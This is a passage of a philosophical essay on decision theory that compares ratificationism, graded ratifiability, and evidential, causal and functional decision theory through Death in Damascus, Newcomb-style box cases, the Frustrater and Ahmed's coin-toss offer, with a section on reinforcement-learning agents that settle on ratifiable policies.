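Tossing the coin is at least as good as either alternative, so it is ratifiable. It also gives the man a 1 in 2 chance of surviving, instead of the 1 in 100 he has if he picks a city himself. Once the coin has landed, he has no reason to go against the result, because it gives him no evidence about what is in the book.

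But Death might resent randomising, a kind of case Paul Weirich described in 1985. If the man randomises, Death will know, abandon the appointment book and come for him wherever he is. U(toss | toss) is then 0, while going straight to either city, given the decision to toss, may still be worth 50. So the mixed act is not ratifiable, and neither is going to either city.

Even a small penalty can make tossing the coin unratifiable. If tossing lowers the man's utility by one point, U(toss | toss) falls to 49 while the alternatives stay at 50. Ratifiability then rules out an option that would raise his chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, because of a loss he would gladly accept. Once he has decided to toss, he believes that the book is equally likely to name either city, so he expects to do one point better by picking a city without tossing.

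Even a free coin helps only if deciding to toss it leaves the man with equal probabilities for the two entries. If Death tends to write "Damascus" when he cannot tell what someone will do, going to Aleppo looks better than tossing. Joyce makes a related point about the Murder Lesion. Suppose Mary learns nothing about whether she has the lesion from deciding to randomise. The chance that she has it stays at 0.3, so shooting is worth 4 and refraining 0. A device that makes her shoot with probability p is worth 4p, which is less than 4 unless p is 1, so no mixed act is ratifiable for her. Joyce adds that people can often go back on a decision to obey a device.

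Armendt warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it, since that may only solve a different problem. He also observes that problems which forbid or penalise mixed acts impose a restriction from outside. Both points seem right, and together they mean that mixed acts can help some people in unstable problems but cannot save ratifiability as a general requirement. Skyrms reaches the same conclusion because randomising may be expensive, and the demon may foresee it or its result.

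Skyrms suggests that someone who foresees that no option is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current U, even though she expects to regret it. Rabinowicz goes further in *Ratifiability and Stability* (1988). He had once thought that stability should count for something in a decision, but he came to believe that it gives no reason for or against an option.

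### When the wrong act passes

A ratificationist could reply that the test applies only when some option can pass it. Joyce formulates this as a weak rule against regret, which says that it is irrational to choose an act you know you will regret choosing if you have an alternative you would not regret. The man in Damascus does not break this rule, because he has no such alternative.

*More decision theory stuff* (Pruss, 2025) gives a case that counts against even this weaker rule. You may take one of three opaque boxes, which a nearly perfect predictor has filled as follows.

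| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Take B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If you decide on A, you will think B contains more, and if you decide on B, you will think A does. If you decide on C, you will expect a dollar there and nothing in A or B. C is therefore the only ratifiable option, even though people who take it leave with one dollar and people who take A leave with a hundred.

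Pruss argues that C is wrong by changing the contents. A now holds $51 and B holds $50 if the predictor foresaw either A or B, and both are still empty if he foresaw C. With these contents, A is ratifiable and clearly the best choice. But the change only made A and B worse and left C as it was, so if C had been right before, it should still be right.

Egan had already raised this kind of objection using the example of a smoker who can choose cigars, cigarettes or neither. Lesions are distributed so that cigar smokers would be better off with cigarettes, cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, and both would be worse off abstaining. People who abstain are best off abstaining. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option, but Egan denies that this makes it the rational one.

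His target is lexical ratificationism, which ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one and otherwise ranks options by V. It works well in simpler cases. Under it, people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the Murder Lesion, where neither act is ratifiable, Mary should refrain, because on Joyce's figures V is −5 for shooting and 0 for refraining. But it also implies that Pruss's chooser should take C. In *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*, Neuteboom follows Anil Gupta in rejecting lexical ratificationism because of a counterexample, and proposes a "two-order" version instead.

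A defender of ratifiability can also appeal to mixed acts. Suppose you use a device that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the predictor, who knows the device but not the result, predicts A and B with the same probabilities. Given that decision, A is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = $120, B is worth 0.6 × 140 + 0.4 × 90 = $120, and C is worth nothing. The mixed act is therefore ratifiable, and anyone who takes the best ratifiable option would choose it over C. But if the predictor puts a dollar in C and nothing in A or B for anyone who randomises, C is again the only ratifiable option. It is hard to believe that penalising randomisation is enough to make C the rational choice.

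Several options can also be ratifiable at once. In a simpler case from Pruss, the predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he thinks you will choose, and taking box A has a $10 fee. Both boxes are ratifiable. If you think there is a 75 per cent chance that you will take A, then under causal decision theory you should take it and pay the fee, since U is about 65 for A and 25 for B. Pruss finds this pointless, since you will almost certainly get the $100 either way. A reader of his post suggested choosing the best of the ratifiable options, which gives the right answer here.

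### Degrees of ratifiability

Another response is to ask how well each option does on the test instead of whether it passes. For a choice between A and B, Pruss calculates

d(A) = U(A | A) − U(B | A)

and recommends the option with the larger d. He later discovered that David James Barnett had already proposed an equivalent theory, called graded ratifiability, in 2022. An option is ratifiable if its degree is zero or more, but options with negative degrees can still be compared. In the case with the fee, d is 90 for box A and 110 for box B. (Pruss gives about 100 for B, which leaves out the fee that you would save.)

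The same formula gives these degrees for the cases discussed so far, if going to Aleppo costs the man one point:

| Problem | Degrees of ratifiability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes 1,000; one box −1,000 | Take both |
| Death in Damascus, costly journey | Stay −97; go −99 | Stay |
| The button that kills psychopaths | Refrain −10; press −89 | Refrain |
| Murder Lesion, Joyce's figures | Shoot −5; refrain −7.5 | Shoot |

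The theory's verdict on Damascus is attractive because neither city is safe, so the man may as well not travel. Its verdict on the button is also the one nearly everyone accepts. But it implies that Mary should shoot, which Egan considers plainly irrational. The theory gives this verdict because a negative degree of ratifiability only measures foreseeable regret, and Mary would regret refraining more than shooting.

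Pruss is not satisfied with the theory either. He calls it gerrymandered and does not know how to extend it to three options. The obvious extension compares each option with its best rival. In his three-box case, that gives −40 for A, −60 for B and 1 for C, so the theory would again recommend C, the box with a dollar in it.

### Machines that learn their way to a ratifiable policy

Some learning machines end up making ratifiable decisions, though nobody programmed them to test for ratifiability. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that try actions, estimate the reward each one brings, and increasingly favour the actions with the highest estimates. The rewards depend both on the action and on the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action. For example, other drivers may cut off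 a self-driving car more often once they know that cars of its type always drive cautiously.

Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act, which gives Jeffrey the separation he needed between the two. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner is following that policy. They proved that if the learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate. If another action did better under the policy, the learner would eventually discover this by trying it, and would start to take it more often.

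In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p earns on average 10p when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking both earns 5 more on average whatever p is, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that settles on that policy earns 5 a round, while one that always took one box would earn 10.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, and this is also the best policy. But some learners cannot reach it. An epsilon-greedy learner, a common kind, takes whichever action currently looks best except for occasional experiments, so it never chooses evenly between two actions. It keeps favouring one city until its estimate for that city falls below its estimate for the other, then switches. A softmax learner gives better-looking actions higher probabilities and gradually becomes more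 decisive. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the softmax learner reliably found this policy if it became decisive slowly enough.

They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment's responses depend continuously on the policy, but that softmax learners can still fail to reach one. In a three-action problem they constructed, the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. A learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, and its policy almost surely never settles.

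These results cover learners that assign values to individual actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, instead built an agent that scores whole policies, each by its worst expected reward among the hypotheses the agent cannot rule out. In a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent. They report that the same approach finds the best policies in Death in Damascus, including the version with unequal payoffs. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. The 2021 theorem does not apply to this agent because it scores policies rather than individual actions.

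### Does a ratificationist distrust itself?

Ratificationism comes closer than causal decision theory to a rule about self-distrust, because it forbids acting on a judgment that you expect to reject once you have adopted it. A person who follows it does not open Schwarz's white box, even though it has the higher U, because she expects to reject that choice once she has made it.

Her caution does not satisfy the first of the three conditions, though, because she does not expect her considered judgment to be mistaken. She expects a provisional judgment to fail, so she does not act on it. The judgment she does act on has passed the test, which means she does not expect to find any alternative better once she has decided.

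Someone with no ratifiable option may still have no reason to doubt her judgment. Such cases look more promising as models of self-distrust because even a ratificationist must then do something she will wish she had not done. Under graded ratifiability, for example, the man should stay in Damascus even though he is expected to rate Aleppo 97 points higher. But he has no reason to doubt that staying has the higher degree of ratifiability. Skyrms's result about self-knowledge implies that he cannot be sure he will do what he judges best unless his probabilities are even, but it leaves open whether that judgment is good.

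A ratificationist could defer to someone else if doing so were itself ratifiable. Her reason would then be that deferring passes a test she applies and trusts. In Harper's version of the story, tossing a coin also passes that test, even though a coin has no judgment to defer to.

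## Why do evidential and functional decision theory find the problem easy?

The man in Damascus cannot settle on a city because his U for each one depends on where he expects to go. V does not depend on that expectation and is 1 for each city, so an evidential decision theorist is indifferent between them. If the journey takes one point off both outcomes of going, V(go) becomes 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, while V(stay) is still 1, so the man should stay.

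The man's confidence about what he will do does not affect this calculation. V(go) uses the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the man goes there, which is 0.99 whether he has nearly made up his mind to go or has barely considered it. Deciding to stay makes him surer that Death is coming to Damascus, but it does not change what he would expect on learning that he stays or that he goes, so he has no reason to reconsider.

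There is an exception when he is almost certain what he will do. If he gave going to Aleppo no chance, V(go) would be undefined. If he gave it a tiny chance, V(go) might reflect whatever freak event could get him there. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent may take $1 or $100, but very occasionally a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so under evidential decision theory she should take the $1.

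### Managing the news

A causal decision theorist will object to the man's calm. Once the man has decided to stay in Damascus, he is 99 per cent sure that Death is on the way there and that Aleppo is safe, and he could still leave. He stays because leaving would be evidence that Death is in Aleppo, even though it would not cause Death to be there.

In 1981 David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and Levinstein (2017) quote him and agree in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In the usual example, a gene gives people both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then bad news, since smokers tend to have the gene. A person who follows V may give up a pleasure to avoid the news, even though abstaining doesn't change whether she has the gene.

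Ellery Eells answered on behalf of evidential decision theory that a person who knows her own mind would not get this news from her act. The gene can affect her decision only through her beliefs and desires, because those are what decisions depend on in this kind of theory. If she has already noticed her craving, then lighting a cigarette tells her nothing more about her genes. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Eells's claim is that

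P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

for any act A and state S. Once she knows T, her acts are no longer evidence about the states, so V equals U and the two theories give the same advice. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence, after an imagined case in which a person feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the million is in Newcomb's opaque box. Someone who felt the tickle would learn nothing about the box from his own choice.

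Critics objected that Eells had not explained how a person comes to know T. In Simon Huttegger's more recent version, she learns it by deliberating. Khan describes two processes in this deliberation. Her probability for each act rises or falls according to whether its V is higher or lower than the other act's, much as in Skyrms's model. Separately, her acts gradually lose their value as evidence, so that the probability of a state given one act moves towards its probability given the other.

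In Newcomb's problem this always ends with two boxes. Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box, and b the probability that it is full if she takes both. Then

V(both) − V(one) = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × (a − b)

At the start, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so taking one box looks far better. This advantage shrinks as a and b approach each other, and once the gap is below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better. This holds however a and b come together and wherever they meet.

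### Why the reconciliation is harder in Damascus

Khan applies the same method to Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10 and the journey costing 1. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and f the probability that he is in Aleppo if she flees. Then V(stay) = 10s and V(flee) = 9 − 10f, so

V(stay) − V(flee) = 10 × (s + f) − 9

The comparison now depends on the sum of the two probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on their difference. Deliberation makes s and f equal, so their difference is zero, but it doesn't determine their sum. She should stay if s rises from 0.01 to f's value of 0.99, and flee if f falls from 0.99 to s's value of 0.01.

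Khan thinks it most plausible that s and f move towards each other by equal amounts, since both initially reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more weight. Their sum then stays at 1, and they meet at 0.5. Staying beats fleeing by one point both at the beginning (0.1 against −0.9) and at the end (5 against 4), so the reflection doesn't change the original evidential advice.

Khan wants to reconcile this with Joyce's causal theory, on which the only ratifiable option is a mixed act. Khan gives the probability of fleeing in that act as 0.474. (If Death is right 99 times in 100, the tie actually comes at about 0.45, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.) If s and f move by equal amounts, the evidential agent can end with that probability of fleeing only if she began with it and s + f began at exactly 0.9, in which case deliberation hasn't changed her probability of fleeing.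 Otherwise s and f must take some less natural route, and her probability of fleeing must change at just the right speed to reach the required value as s and f meet. Khan calls this kind of reconciliation forced.

The two theories may be closer than that makes them sound. Joyce permits either act at the tie, so an evidential agent who stays is doing something Joyce allows. But I doubt that the tickle defence fits this story. An agent who finishes deliberating with s and f at 0.5 gives herself an even chance of surviving, even though Death has predicted people's final choices correctly 99 times in 100. Huttegger grants that deliberation may fail to make acts and states independent when a predictor knows more about how someone decides than the person does. Death seems to be such a predictor. If so, the evidential agent should keep the V figures she started with, and stay.

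### Choosing the output of a procedure

Under functional decision theory, the man should also stay. Yudkowsky and Soares designed it to use some of the correlations that are left out of causal decision theory, but not all of those used in evidential decision theory. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, because both are computing the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

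Functional decision theorists think a good predictor and the person she predicts are related like two calculators computing the same function. She has worked out what his way of deciding will produce, so her prediction and his act both depend on the same function. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case.

To state the theory exactly they borrow an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a set of probabilities and a graph showing which variables depend on which. The instruction do(X = x) sets the variable X to x, recalculates everything that depends on X, and leaves the rest alone. The three theories then differ only in the probability by which they weight the utility u(A, S):

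| Theory | Probability used for state S when evaluating act A |
|---|---|
| Evidential | P(S \| A) |
| Causal | P(S \| do(act = A)) |
| Functional | P(S \| do(output = A)) |

The causal line gives back U, because the act cannot influence S and so P(S | do(act = A)) is just P(S). In the functional line, "output" stands for what the agent's decision procedure yields when it runs on the beliefs and evidence he actually has. The rule is to choose the act that maximises

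F(A) = Σ P(S | do(output = A)) × u(A, S)

In Death in Damascus, the graph has one arrow from the output to the man's act and another from the output to Death's prediction. Setting the output to "go" therefore puts the man in Aleppo and, with probability 0.99, puts Death there too. With the costly journey, F is 1 for staying and 0 for going, and V has the same values.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death is infallible, the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000. Their functional agent, Fiona, compares dying in Damascus with dying in Aleppo $1,000 poorer, and stays in Damascus. At Joyce's equilibrium, their causal agent, Carl, has a 49.95 per cent chance of fleeing to Aleppo, in which case he loses $1,000 and still dies.

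Gibbard and Harper said that any reason the man has for thinking he will go to Aleppo is a reason to stay in Damascus, and vice versa. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this holds only if he imagines changing his decision while the entry in Death's book stays the same. Fiona, their functional decision theorist, imagines the entry changing along with the decision. A causal decision theorist will say that the entry is already written, so the man should hold it fixed. We need some reason beyond Death in Damascus itself to prefer one way of imagining the alternatives.

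### A mountain and a blackmailer

Soares and Levinstein try to supply one with a case they call Death on Olympus. Travel to Aleppo is now free, but the agent can also pay to climb Mount Olympus, where people who die get to talk with the gods. Death again predicts perfectly where she will be. The payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
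| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better than the mountain, so no standard causal theory permits her to climb. Yet she will get 0 in either city and 500 on the mountain, so evidential and functional decision theory both recommend climbing. In the journal version, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise highlight a case in which they say the best action is causally dominated.

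This case is stronger than the original because it doesn't matter how a causal agent deliberates or breaks ties. But a causal decision theorist can still reply that on the mountain, with Death beside her, she could have had 1,000 by being in either city. The two sides disagree about whether she "could have", so the example makes the drawback of the causal answer vivid without proving that answer wrong.

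The evidential and functional theories disagree about another kind of letter from a predictor. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He writes that he has sent the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The possibilities are as follows.

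| | House is sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives. Given that she pays, the house is certainly sound, so paying has a V of −1,000. Given that she refuses, it certainly has termites, so refusing has a V of −1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore pay. Under functional decision theory, she compares whole rows. Whether she would pay affects whether the predictor writes to her, but not whether the house has termites. The first row is therefore worse by $1,000 whenever the house is sound, so she should refuse.

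The tickle defence does not help the evidential agent here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, and even if she already knows that she is going to pay. An evidentialist can correctly reply that everyone who pays on receiving such a letter has a sound house, but those houses would have been sound whether or not their owners paid, and anyone known to pay is a source of income for the predictor.

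### Supposing the impossible

Functional decision theory avoids that result by relying on a fact about what would have happened if a procedure had produced a different output, and it is not clear that there is such a fact. If the man's procedure yields "stay" when run on his beliefs and values, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 yields 7336, so supposing that it yields "go" means supposing something mathematically false.

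Schwarz presses this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that understanding, if the procedure had yielded "go", Death would have been in both Aleppo and Damascus. An agent could try to block this by staying certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing the falsehood, but its degrees of belief would then break the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether the procedure's answers to other problems would change. If they can, the theory may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

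Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. And an agent needs only enough of this skill to judge how a prediction of her act would differ if she acted differently. The comparison seems to me to help only partly, because mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas Fiona is meant to keep reasoning this way when she is almost certain what her procedure yields.

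Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, makes a bolder reply in comments on a critique by the philosopher William MacAskill. Demski argues that a causal agent can face the same difficulty. If the agent is a computer program in a world that physics describes mathematically, it also has to ask what would happen if a certain computation came out differently. Demski concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach avoided it. Demski also says that methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims answer part of the worry about incoherent beliefs, though they do not yet supply the suppositions that the theory needs.

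The verdict on Damascus can hold without a solution. Schwarz himself wonders why the agent should not simply suppose that he is the kind of person who chooses a given act in this situation. People of different kinds are possible. If the man were the kind who goes to Aleppo, Death would almost certainly have foreseen it, so he may as well be the kind who stays in Damascus and avoids the journey.

### Which processes run the same procedure?

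Functional decision theory also needs a criterion for when two things are computing the same function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign convention for the sign is the reverse of ours, and different algorithms if the conventions match. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact beyond how people choose to read the display. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run your procedure, or about what you ought to do. On a permissive reading, some part of the American economy might also happen to match your procedure, and you would have to imagine it changing along with your choice.

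A predictor may not need to run anything like your decision procedure. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. Your choice and the prediction then seem merely correlated, so functional decision theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes. But the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

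This matters for Death in Damascus because Gibbard and Harper say that Death's predictions are highly reliable but not how he makes them. If he models the man's reasoning, a functional agent stays in Damascus. If he relies on a statistical pattern, such as frightened men from one district usually heading for Aleppo, then changing the output of the man's procedure does not change the entry in the book. A functional agent must then treat the entry as fixed, as a causal agent does, and the instability returns. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer in both cases, provided the pattern still holds for a man who knows as much about himself as this one does.

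Soares and Levinstein face a related difficulty with the Murder Lesion. In their version, 20 per cent of people have the lesion, hitting Alfred is worth 10, and missing is worth −30. A lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function, so they have to suppose that it sometimes overrides the function. When the function is in control, its output is no evidence of a lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and the agent should shoot. This answer is unlikely to satisfy Egan. Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who do not, because of factors outside the function's control, and they say that other ways of filling in the story could give other answers.

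Demski replies to MacAskill that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation already needs facts about which computations are taking place. Demski agrees that a good account of these facts must exclude the economy, and does not claim to have one. On nationality, Demski is content for the theory to recommend taking two boxes against some weak predictors. A person's choice might also slightly influence, in the relevant sense, how she should imagine similar people choosing.

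MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory applies even when everyone agrees about the predictor's methods. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, left a note explaining that she simulated you and put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that you would take Right. The theory recommends taking Left, because people whose decision procedure yields "Left" almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each act will bring about, you should choose the one with the better outcome.

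Demski compares this complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational. Taking Left saves $100 at almost no risk, judged by the probabilities before you saw the bomb. I find this reply hard to accept for someone who can see the bomb and walk away. But the man in Damascus has not read the book, so you can agree that he should stay without agreeing that someone who sees the bomb should take Left.

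### Expecting to die without expecting to err

Both kinds of agent stay in Damascus when the journey costs something, and both are 99 per cent sure that they will die there. Each agent judges, by its own standard, that staying is at least as good as going, and acts on that judgment. Expecting to die does not meet the first condition for self-distrust, which requires the agent to expect that its judgment is wrong.

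The evidential agent accepts that Aleppo is probably safe and that he would probably have lived if he had gone there with Death's book unchanged. He doesn't see this as an objection to staying. He judged staying to be slightly better news than going because people who go to Aleppo do as badly as those who stay and also pay for the journey. Finding Death at the door gives him no reason to think that judgment was wrong.

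The functional agent doesn't even think he passed up a safe city. He thinks that if he had chosen Aleppo, Death would have been there too, at least if Death predicts by modelling his reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where Death never errs, the agent thinks no option would have saved him.

Both agents stay in Damascus because staying spares them the journey, and they are right that it does. They almost certainly won't be safe there, but their choice doesn't depend on expecting to be safe.

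## Which theories pay to let someone else choose?

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed imagines a merchant who offers the man in Damascus the toss of a fair coin for a small fee. The man goes to Aleppo if it lands heads and stays in Damascus if it lands tails. Death has foreseen whether he will accept the offer but cannot foresee how the coin will land. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Ahmed argues that you should prefer to play hide-and-seek against someone who cannot predict where you will hide than against someone who can. He concludes that causal decision theory is false because it implies otherwise.

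The coin has no judgment of its own, so it is a delegate only in a weak sense. But we can still use the offer to ask what each kind of agent would give up to avoid choosing a city himself, and why.

### What a coin toss is worth

Ahmed counts survival as 10 and leaves the fee as an arbitrary small amount. The figures below are new calculations, not Ahmed's. They use the earlier Damascus numbers, with survival worth 100, Death right 99 times in 100 and a free journey, plus a merchant's fee of 5.

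| | The book reads "Damascus" | The book reads "Aleppo" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | 45 | 45 |

Each 45 is the average of 95, for surviving after paying the fee, and −5, for paying it and dying anyway.

An evidential agent pays because buying has a news value of 45, while going to either city by his own choice has a news value of 1. He would pay any fee below 49. A functional agent also pays, provided that Death predicts him by modelling his reasoning. If the man's procedure yields "buy", Death can predict the purchase but must still guess where the coin will send him. Soares and Levinstein describe the purchase as a way of becoming opaque to Death, even though Death made his prediction first.

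A causal agent refuses the coin. Let q be his probability that the book reads "Aleppo". His U is then 100q for staying and 100 × (1 − q) for going. These add up to 100, so at least one city is worth 50 or more to him, while the toss is worth only 45. This holds whatever he believes about Death and however small the fee is. In Soares and Levinstein's version, life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so the toss is worth $499 and the better city at least $500. They find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of causal decision theory would refuse the coin in practice.

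More deliberation does not change the causal agent's answer. In *On Dicing with Death*, a dissertation defending causal decision theory against Ahmed, Lu (2018) accepts Ahmed's mathematics and works out where deliberation ends. At an equilibrium, every act the agent might still perform must have the same U. The toss can never have the same U as both cities, so the only equilibrium gives each city a probability of one half and the toss zero.

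Paying for the toss isn't ratifiable, just as tossing a coin wasn't when it cost one point. If Death's entry for people who buy the toss is equally likely to name either city, then once the man has decided to buy, each city has a U of 50 and the toss has a U of 45. Neither city is ratifiable either, so he has no ratifiable option.

Ratificationists can still pay if they have a rule for cases where no option is ratifiable. Under lexical ratificationism, the agent then maximises V, so she buys the toss. Under graded ratifiability, she compares how badly each option fails. Given that she buys, buying is 5 points worse than either city. Given that she stays in Damascus or goes to Aleppo, her choice is 44 points worse than buying. Buying fails by less, so she buys. If the fee is f, buying falls short by f and each city by 49 − f, so she will pay up to 24.5, half of what the evidential agent would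 pay.

### A delegate who knows something

A guide could replace the coin. She has a source close to Death and picks the safe city 70 per cent of the time, whichever city is in the book. Death cannot foresee her choice, and she also charges 5, so handing her the choice is worth 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65. The guide and her figures are again new here, not Ahmed's.

Hiring her is ratifiable. If the man has decided to hire her, and Death's entry for people who hire her is equally likely to be either city, then each city has a U of 50 and hiring her has a U of 65, so he has no reason to change his mind.

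Hiring the guide is also the causal agent's only equilibrium. If he might still go to either city in equilibrium, each city would need a U of at least 65 to match the guide, but the two cities' values always add up to 100. If he might still go to just one of them, that chance makes Death a little more likely to be there than in the other city, so its U is below 50. Either way he would do better to hire the guide, so he has reason to change his beliefs until he is certain that he will hire the guide.

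Before he gets there, though, one of the cities can have a higher U than hiring the guide. If he is 90 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo and 10 per cent sure that he will stay, staying has a U of 89.2, well above the 65 for hiring her. As long as he gives no probability to hiring her, doing so has the highest U only while his probability of going to Aleppo is between about 0.35 and 0.65. On Armendt's unadorned causal decision theory, if he has to act while he is 90 per cent sure of Aleppo, he should turn the guide away and stay in Damascus. Joyce would object that he has not yet used all his evidence about what he is going to do. If he keeps deliberating, cautiously enough, he ends up hiring her.

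| Agent | Value of the better city | Coin toss (45) | Guide (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential or functional | 1 | Buys | Hires |
| Causal, at equilibrium | 50 | Refuses | Hires |
| Causal, 90 per cent sure of going to Aleppo | 89.2 | Refuses | Refuses |

The causal agent at equilibrium and the evidential agent both hire the guide, but for different reasons. We can tell the reasons apart by making Death worse at predicting. If Death is right only half the time, the man's choice of city is no evidence that he chose wrongly, so he has no reason to distrust it. The causal agent still hires the guide, because 65 is still more than 50. He is paying for her information about the book.

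The evidential agent loses interest in the coin in the same circumstances. If Death is right with probability r, a city that the man chooses himself has a news value of 100 × (1 − r), so the coin, which he buys to be less predictable, is worth its price only if r is above 0.55. With Death right 99 times in 100, he would even hire a guide who led nine clients in ten to their deaths, as long as he could not hear her answer first and do the opposite. A causal agent would never hire her, but the evidential agent values her at 10 − 5 = 5 and his own choice at 1.

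### An envelope instead of a coin

The toss still leaves the man with an even chance of dying. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells removed the gamble in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), with a case they call the Frustrater. *An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) restates the case. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has already divided $100 between the boxes, based on what he predicted she would take.

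| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The boxes are like the two cities, and taking the envelope lets the agent avoid a choice between them that she can expect to get wrong. If the predictor is very reliable, taking a box has a news value close to 0, so an evidential agent takes the envelope. Because the boxes hold $100 between them, the U of A and the U of B add up to 100 whatever the agent believes. At least one box therefore always has a U of at least 50, which is more than the envelope's, so a causal agent never takes the envelope.

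Spencer and Wells think taking the envelope is the only rational choice. *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (Borchert 2023) sets out their argument, which imagines two people who face the Frustrater many times. One always takes the envelope and wins $40 each time, while the other always takes a box and nearly always wins nothing. If both care only about money, it is hard to see what the second person is doing right.

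People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long argued this way, but Borchert doubts that the argument can be sound in general. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and a few people have a fetish for taking only one. The predictor will usually have put a million dollars in front of them, and they will usually leave richer than everyone else. Yet causal and evidential decision theorists typically agree that someone who can see the money should take both boxes.

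The comparison with Newcomb's problem can also help Spencer and Wells. Two-boxers can say that they never had a chance at the million, because the opaque box was empty. Someone who finds box A empty cannot say this, because box B had $100 in it. Similarly, in Damascus, about ten in a thousand men who refuse the coin can expect to live, compared with about 500 in a thousand who buy the toss, even though both groups have the same two cities to choose from and one of them is safe.

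### Paying for what you already have

Joyce replied in a 2018 chapter that the coin gives the man nothing he does not already have. Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, a later paper that adapts the case, reports the argument. If the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he is 50 per cent confident that going to Aleppo would certainly save him and 50 per cent confident that it would certainly kill him. If he tosses the coin, he is certain that he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. He rates his chances the same either way, so buying the toss would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

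This is correct about the man's beliefs at the tie, but those beliefs will not last. If he chooses for himself, he knows in advance that he will put his chance of survival at 1 in 100 as soon as he knows which city he is going to. If the coin chooses, he will still put it at 1 in 2 after it lands. A causal agent has to regard this difference as irrelevant to what he should pay, since choosing a city does not cause Death to be there.

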